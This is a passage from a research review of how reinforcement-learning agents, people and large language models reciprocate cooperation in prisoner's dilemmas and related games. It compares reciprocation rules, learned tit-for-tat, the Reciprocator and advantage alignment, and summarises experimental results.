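Damer and Gini's particle filter works only when all payoffs are known and all actions are observable. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a recurrent neural network, which processes images one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They trained it on games in which the partner used one of its two original policies, labelled 1 for cooperative and 0 for defecting. They also trained the network to reconstruct the images, which helped it pick out useful features.

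The network outputs the probability that the partner is using the cooperative policy, which is different from the partner's degree of cooperation. A network trained this way could have assigned every mixed policy to one extreme or the other. Wang and colleagues tested it with partners whose cooperation levels were spaced 0.1 apart, and found that the average output rose almost linearly with the partner's true level. The line depended on the agent's own policy, so they fitted one for each of the agent's policies and used the closest one to correct the output during play.

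The correction matters because training in Apple-Pear weighted mistakes about defecting partners twice as heavily as mistakes about cooperative ones. With evenly balanced evidence, a network trained this way should estimate a partner's cooperativeness at about 1/3 instead of 1/2. An uncorrected underestimate larger than *R* would stop two agents from becoming more cooperative. The test partners were also mixtures of the policies the network had trained on, so its accuracy is only weak evidence of how well it would judge a partner that learned to play in some other way.

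### Results in the two games

During play, the agent smooths its readings of the partner's cooperativeness, adds its reciprocation level *R*, and switches to the mixed policy with that weight. Wang and colleagues don't state the value of *R* they used, only that it can be quite low.

Wang and colleagues ran self-play with both agents starting as cooperators, both as defectors, and one of each in either order. The agents reached full cooperation in all four cases. The published curves show the hardest case, in which both start by defecting. In Apple-Pear, the agents needed only a few episodes of up to 100 steps each. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent near its favourite fruit takes it whatever its policy, which makes it look cooperative. The agents therefore reached cooperation quickly partly because they overestimated each other's cooperativeness, as probably also happened at *R* =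 0 in Damer and Gini's experiments. Cooperation took longer to reach in Fruit Gathering, where the main sign of it is that an agent rarely fires.

In the other test, the partner alternated between its cooperative and defecting policies without warning, every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. Detection was less accurate when the partner switched quickly.

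These are the only two comparisons, and they use different measures. Wang and colleagues do not report that the agent got a higher payoff than an agent that always defected, and it probably didn't. The partner switched policies on a fixed schedule, so cooperating could not make it cooperate more, and in a prisoner's dilemma defection gives a higher payoff against either policy. The test shows that the agent can follow a changing partner. Only self-play shows a benefit from reciprocating, and without a run at *R* = 0 or a comparison with tit-for-tat, nobody can tell how much of that benefit came from the added cooperativeness.

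### Where does the addition go?

Equation 15 in Wang and colleagues' paper is the smoothing formula described earlier, which adds 1 − *α* times an old value to *α* times the latest reading. They first describe the new value as an estimate of the partner's cooperativeness, but then define the old value as the agent's own cooperativeness in the previous step. The agent then plays the new value plus *R*, but their description makes it unclear whether the next step's old value includes *R*.

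If the value is an estimate of the partner, the addition stays outside the formula. Two agents then climb by *α* times *R* per step, and a defector gets *R*. If the value is the agent's own cooperativeness, each addition feeds into the next one. Two agents then climb by the full *R* per step. With an unconditional defector, the agent's level keeps rising until the share lost to smoothing equals the addition, which happens at

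*R*/*α*

Except at the upper and lower limits, feeding *R* back into the value has the same effect as adding *R*/*α* outside it, so the two versions are the same rule with different additions. In both, the speed of the climb is *α* times the permanent gift to a defector, so an agent that smooths heavily must have either a slow climb or a large gift.

In Apple-Pear, *α* was 1, so the versions are identical. In Fruit Gathering, *α* was 0.02, so feeding back an addition of 0.1 would be like adding 5. An agent that started at 0 would be cooperating fully with a defector after 12 steps. An agent already at 1 would stay there, because it would lose 0.02 and gain 0.1 at each step. Any *R* of 0.02 or more would have this result.

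That combination is unlikely, because Wang and colleagues' agent earned more in the experiments than one that always cooperated. An agent that never stopped cooperating could hardly have done so. Wang and colleagues must have kept the addition outside the formula or used a very small *R*. Any reimplementation should keep it outside.

Even the safe version reacts slowly. After a fully cooperative partner starts defecting, the estimate takes about 34 steps to fall by half and 114 to fall to a tenth. Basing each reading on the last 50 images adds further delay. If the partner switched every 100 steps, the agent would spend most of its time adjusting to the last switch.

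### Adding up what the partner gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already adapted tit-for-tat to video games. They also train two policies, a selfish one and one that maximises the players' total payoff, but their agent never mixes them. It starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with what a cooperative partner would have done. If they differ, the agent simulates the rest of the game after each of the two actions and records how much the partner stands to gain from the one it chose. When the accumulated gains pass a threshold, the agent plays selfishly just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

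In Coins, one of their test games, an agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was in the partner's colour. The table gives average payoffs per game. The last strategy defects permanently after any action that departs from its own cooperative policy.

| Agent | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff with a selfish partner | Selfish partner's payoff | Cooperative partner's payoff |
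|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 109 | 68 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | 2 | −56 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 32 | 65 |
| Defects for good | 2 | 2 | 3 | −56 |

The unforgiving strategy did as badly as selfishness because two cooperative agents rarely choose exactly the same moves. The learned tit-for-tat agent measures the partner's gain instead of comparing moves, so it overlooks harmless differences. A partner earned 33 more by cooperating with it than by being selfish. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a new selfish learner with this agent, the learner began to cooperate. When paired with an agent that always cooperated or always defected, the learner learned to grab every coin.

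This rule has an advantage over the reciprocation rule when cooperation is near its maximum. A partner that holds back slightly can profit from a reciprocating agent indefinitely, but under this rule its small gains add up until the agent punishes it. The two rules are more alike with a persistent defector. The learned tit-for-tat agent returns to cooperation after each punishment, so it earned 16 less with a selfish partner than it would have by being selfish too. It also needs a model of the game that is good enough to simulate, and enough computing time to run simulations during play.

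### Watching only one's own rewards

The same two researchers then proposed a method that needs much less computation. In Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, the agent doesn't observe its partner. It cooperates as long as its own average reward stays above a threshold and plays selfishly otherwise. The threshold lies between what it would earn from mutual cooperation and from cooperating with a defector, usually close to the mutual cooperation reward. Damer had objected that a single high or low payoff may be an accident, and averaging over a long game removes much of that problem.

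One test of the method was a fishing game whose players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A player can catch a young fish for 1 point or let it swim across and mature, which makes it worth 3 points to the other player. The agent cooperated with cooperators and avoided being fully exploited by defectors. Another test compared the method with learned tit-for-tat in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. In a risky version, the other player has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same.

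| Game | Rule | Payoff with a copy of itself | Loss to a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | Own rewards | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong | Learned tit-for-tat | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Own rewards | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | Learned tit-for-tat | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The rule that needs less computation did at least as well in the ordinary game. In 1,000 steps of the risky game, it took too long to detect a defector, and partners earned more by defecting against it.

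In the graded donation game, suppose the threshold lies a tenth of the way down from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2 to the −1 that a lone cooperator gets, at 1.7. A partner that holds its level at 0.9 leaves a fully cooperative agent with exactly 1.7, so it can hold back just as much as it could under Damer and Gini's rule with *R* = 0.1. The two rules differ after cooperation breaks down. Once a threshold agent's average has dropped below 1.7, it gives nothing, so it does not keep giving to a defector. But two such agents that have both stopped cooperating stay at 0 unless one gives without return until the other's average recovers, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize."

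### Learning to match a partner

Both of those rules switch between two fixed policies. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to learn graded reciprocity while playing, including in larger groups. Their agents, called imitators, play with a selfish learner called the innovator. An imitator gets the ordinary game reward minus a penalty for the squared difference between its own recent "niceness" and the innovator's. It uses a neural network to estimate an action's niceness, defined as the action's effect on the other player's expected future reward. In the game Coins, the network's average estimate was −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost exactly 0 for taking one's own.

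In a game about cleaning a shared river and another about overharvesting apples, four imitators led one innovator to behave much less selfishly. Everyone did better than in groups of selfish learners. Innovators that had learned to help clean the river soon became selfish again when Eccles and colleagues trained them further without imitators.

Imitators match their partner's cooperation and add nothing, so *R* = 0 in this report's terms. The innovator therefore has to cooperate first, which it does by trying random actions during training. Because it is still learning, it can discover that helping brings help in return. A pair of imitators would have no such source of new cooperation.

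In Coins, the imitators beat selfish learners but didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of learned tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think this is because a learner can see the consequences of its behaviour more easily when the other agent switches between full cooperation and full defection than when the response is graded. The reciprocation rule has the same problem, since a partner that learns by trial and error may have trouble connecting a rise of 0.1 in the agent's cooperativeness with its own actions many moves earlier.

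### The Reciprocator

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built an agent called the Reciprocator that keeps a running account with its partner. For each action, it estimates how much better or worse off the other player is than if the acting player had behaved as it usually does. The balance goes up when the partner helps the agent more than the agent helps the partner, and down in the opposite case. The agent then earns an extra reward of

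balance × effect of its own action on the partner

The agent gains by helping a partner that has been generous and by harming one that has been harmful. The balance acts as an attitude that changes during the game. Damer and Gini's agents can only withdraw cooperation, but a Reciprocator's attitude can become negative, which lets the agent take revenge.

Zhou and colleagues compared it with methods for shaping how a partner learns. LOLA, by Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018), calculates how the partner's next learning step will depend on the agent's own behaviour. M-FOS, by Chris Lu and colleagues, uses many training runs to learn how to steer a learning partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is worth about −1 on their scale and constant defection about −2. Each cell gives the average payoff of the agent in that row.

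| Agent | With a Reciprocator | With an ordinary learner | With LOLA | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
| LOLA | −1.08 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.02 | −1.01 |

The Reciprocator cooperated almost fully with every partner. M-FOS exploited it slightly, but exploited an ordinary learner far more, earning −0.65 while the learner got −1.88. M-FOS had the advantage of practising against thousands of parallel copies of its partner. In Coins, two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in earlier work for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its partner's policy.

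The Reciprocator's account measures each action against the partner's usual behaviour, so a partner that always cooperates stops earning credit. In one run against an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator taught its partner to cooperate, exploited it once it had become predictable, and returned to cooperation when the partner started defecting again, after which the cycle repeated. An agent that matches its partner's cooperativeness and adds a little would not do this, because it responds to how much the partner cooperates rather than to departures from the partner's usual level. Zhou and colleagues also set the weight of the extra reward by hand.

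### Advantage alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters in the agent's network, which rules it out for large models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out for a player than that player could have expected at that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage alignment replaces this with

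agent's advantage + *β* × (agent's recent advantages, added up) × partner's advantage

with older advantages counting for less. The number *β* sets the strength of the effect.

The formula has the same form as a payoff in the modified game, but the weight on the partner depends on how well things have recently gone for the agent. Suppose *β* = 1 and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the formula gives −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and the agent learns to cooperate more in that situation. If they add up to −2, the formula gives −7 and the agent learns to cooperate less. If they add up to 0, it gives −1, so without a good history the agent learns to be selfish.

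The formula has no equivalent of *R*. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes when both agents play a Nash equilibrium, such as constant mutual defection. The first cooperative moves therefore have to come from the randomness of agents that are still learning.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, advantage alignment agents consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a negotiation game, ordinary learners demanded as much as possible of everything. Agents trained on the total reward cooperated with each other, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted constant defectors. In one sample game, two of them began by defecting and moved step by step towards cooperation, much as two reciprocating agents do.

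Duque and colleagues also tested their agent in a harvesting game with seven players who see only part of the board, two of whom are exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a standard selfish agent scores 1, their agent averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. They picked the best of ten trained agents, following a contest's procedure, so a typical one may score lower.

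Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to language models. These models have absorbed human norms and often start out cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all three test games: a prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names, a game about dividing items, and one in which players exchange messages before dividing coins. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which cooperated too readily at low reasoning effort.

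With advantage alignment, the models earned higher joint payoffs and still punished greedy partners. A greedy learner that trained against a fixed copy of such a model failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. To limit the computation needed for training, Piche and colleagues estimate advantages by comparing several complete games that start from the same random seed. They also have each agent play against stored earlier versions of itself, so that it doesn't adapt only to the latest one. The method uses the partner's rewards only during training, so the finished model can play with strangers.

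### Cooperation without a rule for reciprocity

Other researchers have tried to get cooperation from agents that maximise only their own reward. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, gave each agent a memory that spans many games, so that it can see its partner learning and account for it. Unlike LOLA, their method doesn't have to differentiate through the partner's learning step.

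They also suggest that such agents cooperate because each tries to extort the other. Against a partner that learns quickly and simply, an agent earns the most by steering it into cooperating more than the agent does. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Damer had found that two strategies tuned to exploit learners can punish each other indefinitely, but those strategies were fixed, whereas these agents keep learning and can change each other's behaviour.

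Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that training against varied partners can replace the special methods. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against a simple strategy with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the moves and adapt during the game. Another agent can exploit this fast adaptation.

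Two quite different learning methods reached cooperation, in averages over ten runs. Both ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, and also when the agents knew from the start who their partner was. In either case, an agent has little reason to adapt to what its partner does during the game, so the partner cannot influence it.

Weis and colleagues also tested the explanation one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against random strategies, after which it could find a good reply to an unfamiliar strategy within a game. They then froze this agent and trained new agents against it, and the new agents learned to extort it. With the more standard learning method, the extorting agent scored about 1.25 a round on average, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When two extorting agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation, but some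 pairs using the standard method later fell back into defection.

The reciprocation rule needs no practice partners, and its behaviour doesn't vary between training runs, but trained agents can learn to distinguish strategies that a single number for cooperativeness would treat as the same. Nobody appears to have tested the two approaches against each other. The result is fairly easy to predict in Weis and colleagues' game, which has the payoffs of a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. With only two actions, a reciprocating agent with *R* = 0.1 that reads its partner's last move plays generous tit-for-tat. The best reply is to cooperate every time, and a trained agent that recognised the strategy should do so. With graded actions, it would presumably learn to stop at 0.9, which earns more.

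## How do people and language models respond to a partner's cooperation?

Damer and Gini designed the reciprocation rule for software, but people and language models also respond to a partner's cooperation, though nobody programmed the rule into them. They could return more cooperation than they receive, the same amount, or slightly less. Returning less amounts to a negative reciprocation level, and cooperation falls when both partners do it.

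### A weight that depends on the partner

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed a model of people that resembles Damer and Gini's agents. A player values its own income plus a weight times its partner's income. The weight is

(*a* + *λb*)/(1 + *λ*)

where *a* is the player's own altruism and *b* is the altruism it believes its partner has, both between −1 and 1. The number *λ* sets how much the partner's altruism matters. At 0 it makes no difference, and at 1 it counts as much as the player's own.

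Levine estimated these numbers mainly from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In 130 games from the last round of earlier experiments, 28 percent of proposers demanded about $5 for themselves, 52 percent about $6, and 20 percent about $7 or more. Responders accepted every $5 demand, about 80 percent of the $6 demands and 65 percent of the $7 demands.

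A fixed weight on the other person's income cannot explain both the demands and the rejections. In Levine's account, the middle group has to be indifferent between accepting $3 from a proposer who keeps $7 and rejecting the offer, which requires a weight of −3/7, or about −0.43. People who always had that weight would do better as proposers by demanding $7 than by demanding $6, but they demanded $6. Demanding $7 would be worth 0.65 × (7 − 0.43 × 3) = 3.71 to them, and demanding $6 would be worth 0.8 × (6 − 0.43 × 4) = 3.43. Levine proposes that a greedy demand makes the proposer look spiteful, so the responder puts a lower weight on that person's income than on other people's.

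His preferred estimates are *λ* = 0.45 and three types of people, with altruism of 0.29, −0.22 and −0.90. The formula then gives these weights when each player knows the other's type:

| Player | With an altruistic partner | With a middle partner | With a spiteful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (28% of people) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Middle (52%) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful (20%) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

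If a player's belief about its partner rises by 0.1, the player's weight rises by about 0.03, compared with 0.1 under the reciprocation rule. The partner's altruism is also a fixed trait in this model, so two players cannot keep raising each other's weights.

Levine took the altruists' value from the last move of a different game, in which players take turns either claiming a growing pot of money or passing it on. He then used the full set of estimates to predict the earlier moves. Players' choices cost them an average of 1.5 cents a game when measured against his model, compared with 14.5 cents when measured against a model of purely selfish players.

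Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objected that if people were as spiteful as Levine's estimates imply, there would be a great deal of vandalism. By his account, the estimates imply that 72 percent of people would pay over 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20 percent would pay over 95 cents. Levine's formula gives lower figures for a stranger of average altruism, about 22 and 69 cents, but the objection still has force. Rotemberg also cites an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which 73 percent of people gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400. To make that trade, a person must value the other's income at least 0.25 times as much as their own, but even Levine's altruists give a stranger's income a weight of only about 0.13.

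Rotemberg suggests instead that most people are mildly altruistic but become angry at anyone who shows less altruism than they consider acceptable. If he is right, people cooperate a little with almost everyone and turn hostile when a partner's altruism falls below some threshold, rather than adjusting smoothly to the partner's attitude.

### Giving slightly less than others

Public goods experiments measure the response to other people's cooperation more directly. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published one with 44 participants in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. A contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three.

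About half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Nearly a third were free riders, who gave nothing no matter how much the others gave. On average, the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did.

Fischbacher and Gächter followed this up in 2010 with 140 people, who filled in the same kind of schedule and also played ten rounds in changing groups. Contributions fell over the rounds, which Fischbacher and Gächter attributed mainly to people's wish to contribute less than others, rather than to changing expectations or the mixture of cooperators and free riders.

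Even a small shortfall has this effect. Suppose everyone gives 90 percent of what the others averaged in the previous round. Contributions that start at 10 tokens fall below 4 by the tenth round, even though no one free rides. If everyone also added one token, contributions would stay at 10. So people in these groups behave like agents with a negative reciprocation level, at least when cooperation is fairly high.

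People can do better in pairs than in groups. Van den Bergh and Dewitte's participants, for example, raised their gifts to a partner that matched them. A member of a group can punish a free rider only by giving less to everyone, including the people who contributed, but someone in a pair can respond to their partner alone.

Experiments with repeated two-player games have not established exactly which strategies people use. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) reviewed these experiments in *Direct reciprocity among humans* and concluded that theory is good at predicting when people cooperate, but much less successful at predicting which strategies they use when a game has no fixed end.

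### Payoffs change the response

A person can also be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free rider in the next. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 138 online workers and 152 students play eight prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and gave no feedback between games.

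Depending on the game, between 27 and 48 percent of people cooperated if and only if the first player had. More than 70 percent changed their strategy at least once. People were more likely to cooperate conditionally when defecting would gain them little and when it would hurt the first player a lot.

Damer and Gini's attitudes lead to the same prediction, because the attitude needed to return cooperation depends on the ratio of the second player's loss to the first player's gain. In Baader and colleagues' games, this ratio ranges from 0.21 to 0.94. Someone with an attitude of 0.5 would return cooperation in four of the eight games and defect in the other four.

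But a fixed attitude does not explain why people refuse to help a defector. In one of the games, if the first player cooperated, the second player gives up 300 by cooperating and the first player gains 410, so the second player's attitude has to be above 0.73. If the first player defected, the second player gives up 110 and the first player gains 600, so an attitude of about 0.18 is enough. A person with a fixed attitude between these values would cooperate with a defector but not with a cooperator. To do the opposite, a person guided only by this attitude would need one above 0.73 toward a cooperator and below 0.18 toward a defector. A dislike of ending up behind the other player could have the same effect.

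In a second experiment, Baader and colleagues studied how individual students responded to cooperation across 64 games. Twelve percent always took the larger payoff and 6 percent always cooperated. Most of the others varied their choices with the payoffs, and 66 percent of all second players put a clearly positive weight on the first player's payoff. These results fit Rotemberg's view of people better than they fit Levine's estimates.

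The payoffs also matter when neither player can see the other's move before choosing. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 people in total. Their most reliable finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection. How much a cooperator stood to lose to a defector had no reliable effect. An agent that estimated a single attitude from a person's behaviour in many different games would therefore miss some of what drives that behaviour.

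### Language models after each possible outcome

Researchers usually test a language model by describing a game in a prompt and asking for a move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their next move after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per outcome. They called the actions L and R and used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

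The table gives the percentage of times that four of the models cooperated. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often each model would cooperate in a long game with a partner who always defects, if the model considered only the previous round.

| Model | Both cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Only the model cooperated | Both defected | Cooperation with a defector |
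|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 2 | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 98 | 26 | 56 | 43 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, played much like Claude Sonnet 4 but cooperated only 54 percent of the time after exploiting its partner. Newer models have superseded all five.

Three of the models in the table would give an unconditional defector three to five times as much as a reciprocating agent with *R* = 0.1 would, because they try cooperating again after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 would cooperate, lose out, defect once and then cooperate again.

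These larger offers do not always help two copies of the same model resume cooperating after one defects by accident. By the same calculation, two copies of Llama 3.3 would need about four rounds to return to full cooperation, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro about nine. Two copies of GPT-4o would defect for good. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns defecting until another mistake occurred, as tit-for-tat players do. Pal and colleagues call Claude's strategy Forgiver, but it is forgiving only after both players have defected.

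When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds to the models, some also responded to the earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. The calculated figures are therefore only a rough guide to longer games.

### What happens in complete games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, recorded complete games played by 25 models. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Random letters stood for the actions. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

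The table shows how often six of the models cooperated after their partner cooperated or defected. The last column estimates how often two copies of the same model would cooperate in the long run, using the formula for two players who react only to each other's last move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Two copies in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
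| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |

The last column also shows the cooperation rate at which a model matches its partner. Claude Opus 4.6 gives slightly more than its partner when the partner cooperates less than 38 percent of the time, and less when the partner cooperates more often than that. People in public goods games also give less than they receive when cooperation is high.

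Part of this shortfall comes from the announced end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10, the last round, which contains one in nine of the moves that follow a partner's move. Without that round, it would have cooperated after a partner's cooperation about 87 percent of the time instead of 77.5 percent. The Claude Opus models cooperated more than half the time in round 10, although nobody could punish them for defecting.

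The low rates of cooperation after defection are harder to interpret. Affonso tested the newest models only against fixed computer strategies, usually in a single game for each pairing. Some of these strategies always defect, so many of the recorded defections came from partners that never cooperated. A model that usually cooperated after a single defection could still have a very low average. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and the larger Claude models as strict reciprocators, but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after 2.8 percent of defections and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after a similar 4.1 percent. Comparing what each model does once a partner has returned to cooperation would distinguish them better.

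How Llama 3.3 70B responds to cooperation depends heavily on the test. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but in Affonso's it usually defected after its partner had cooperated. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes the model as a consistent cooperator that uses cooperative moves as signals to repair trust after an early defection.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) provides the clearest case of exact matching. The models generated aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then played each other. Cooperative strategies from Claude 4.6 cooperated 29.8% of the time with aggressive ones, which cooperated 29.7% of the time in return. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 63.0% and 62.9%. Tit-for-tat would leave a similar gap in a long game if it made one offer of cooperation that its partner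 didn't return. With cooperative partners, the cooperative strategies cooperated almost all the time.

### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat generous partners differently from extortionate ones, which let the model gain from cooperating but keep most of the benefit for themselves. Five fairly small open models each played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four computer strategies, two generous and two extortionate.

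One measure is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The other is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after being exploited.

| Model | Reasoning model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 0.07 | 0.14 |
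| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Yes | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Jung and colleagues conclude that these models adapt better but are short-sighted, while ordinary models comply passively and invite exploitation. The evidence for a general difference between the two kinds is weak, because there are only five models and Olmo's results are close to zero.

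A model can score highly without recognising extortion. The generous strategies open with cooperation and the extortionate ones with defection, so an agent that copied its partner's last move would also score well. A high score also does not mean a high payoff. An agent that always cooperates with the harsher of the two extortionate strategies averages about 1.9 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. The partners are programs that never change, so refusing to cooperate cannot teach them to be fairer, which would otherwise be a reason to refuse.

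Qwen3-8B's reasoning shows why it often defected. It calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* in that round and defecting is worth 4*p* + 1. This is correct for one round but ignores how the partner will respond. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that maximising the payoff in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 0.53 to 0.80, so Qwen3-8B was able to reciprocate but did not always do so without a hint. The same reminder had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

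### Forgiving a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and then always cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated once, then defected in every remaining round. Changing the action names, their order and the cover story did not make it reliably forgiving. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

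The same information also makes people more forgiving. However, GPT-4's partner defected before it had cooperated, so the test does not show how GPT-4 would have treated a lapse by a trusted partner. Developers have long since replaced GPT-4 and the study's other models, which included Claude 2 and Llama 2.

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when their partner defected less than 30 percent of the time, but Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its partner always cooperated. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), language models responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategies.

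The newest test, *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. The researchers told two copies of the same model what had supposedly happened in the previous round and, in most trials, in the round before that. Each copy could send an apology, and then both chose their next move. The table covers cases in which one copy had exploited the other and then apologised.

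| Model | Copy that had defected cooperates | Exploited copy cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

The exploited copies of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro forgave their partner much more often than any of the models listed above from the experiments by Pal and colleagues and by Affonso, but the exploited copy of Mistral Large 3 did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after 0.4 percent of defections in Affonso's games and 46 percent in this test. The partner in this test had apologised, and the models knew of at most two rounds, whereas some of Affonso's partners defected throughout the game.

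The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the apology, because the models chose when to apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting, so there are few cases without an apology to compare. The exploited copy cooperated 76 percent of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 apologised and 46 percent when it did not, but whatever made the model apologise may also have made it more cooperative. Mistral's apologies were not reliably followed by cooperation. When it knew only the latest outcome and its partner had just exploited it, in all 30 trials Mistral apologised and both copies then defected.

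In a second experiment, an apologising copy could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro offered this compensation after defecting, both copies then cooperated. This did not happen with Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### Rising cooperation in a graded game

All of these tests offered only two actions, so the models could not make a small addition except by cooperating at random. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a game with degrees of cooperation. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly chose how much of a product to make. Higher output lowers the price for both, so an agent cooperates by producing less. An agent that produces *x* while its partner produces *y* earns

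15*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*)

If each considers only its own profit, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both hold back to 3.75, each earns about 28.

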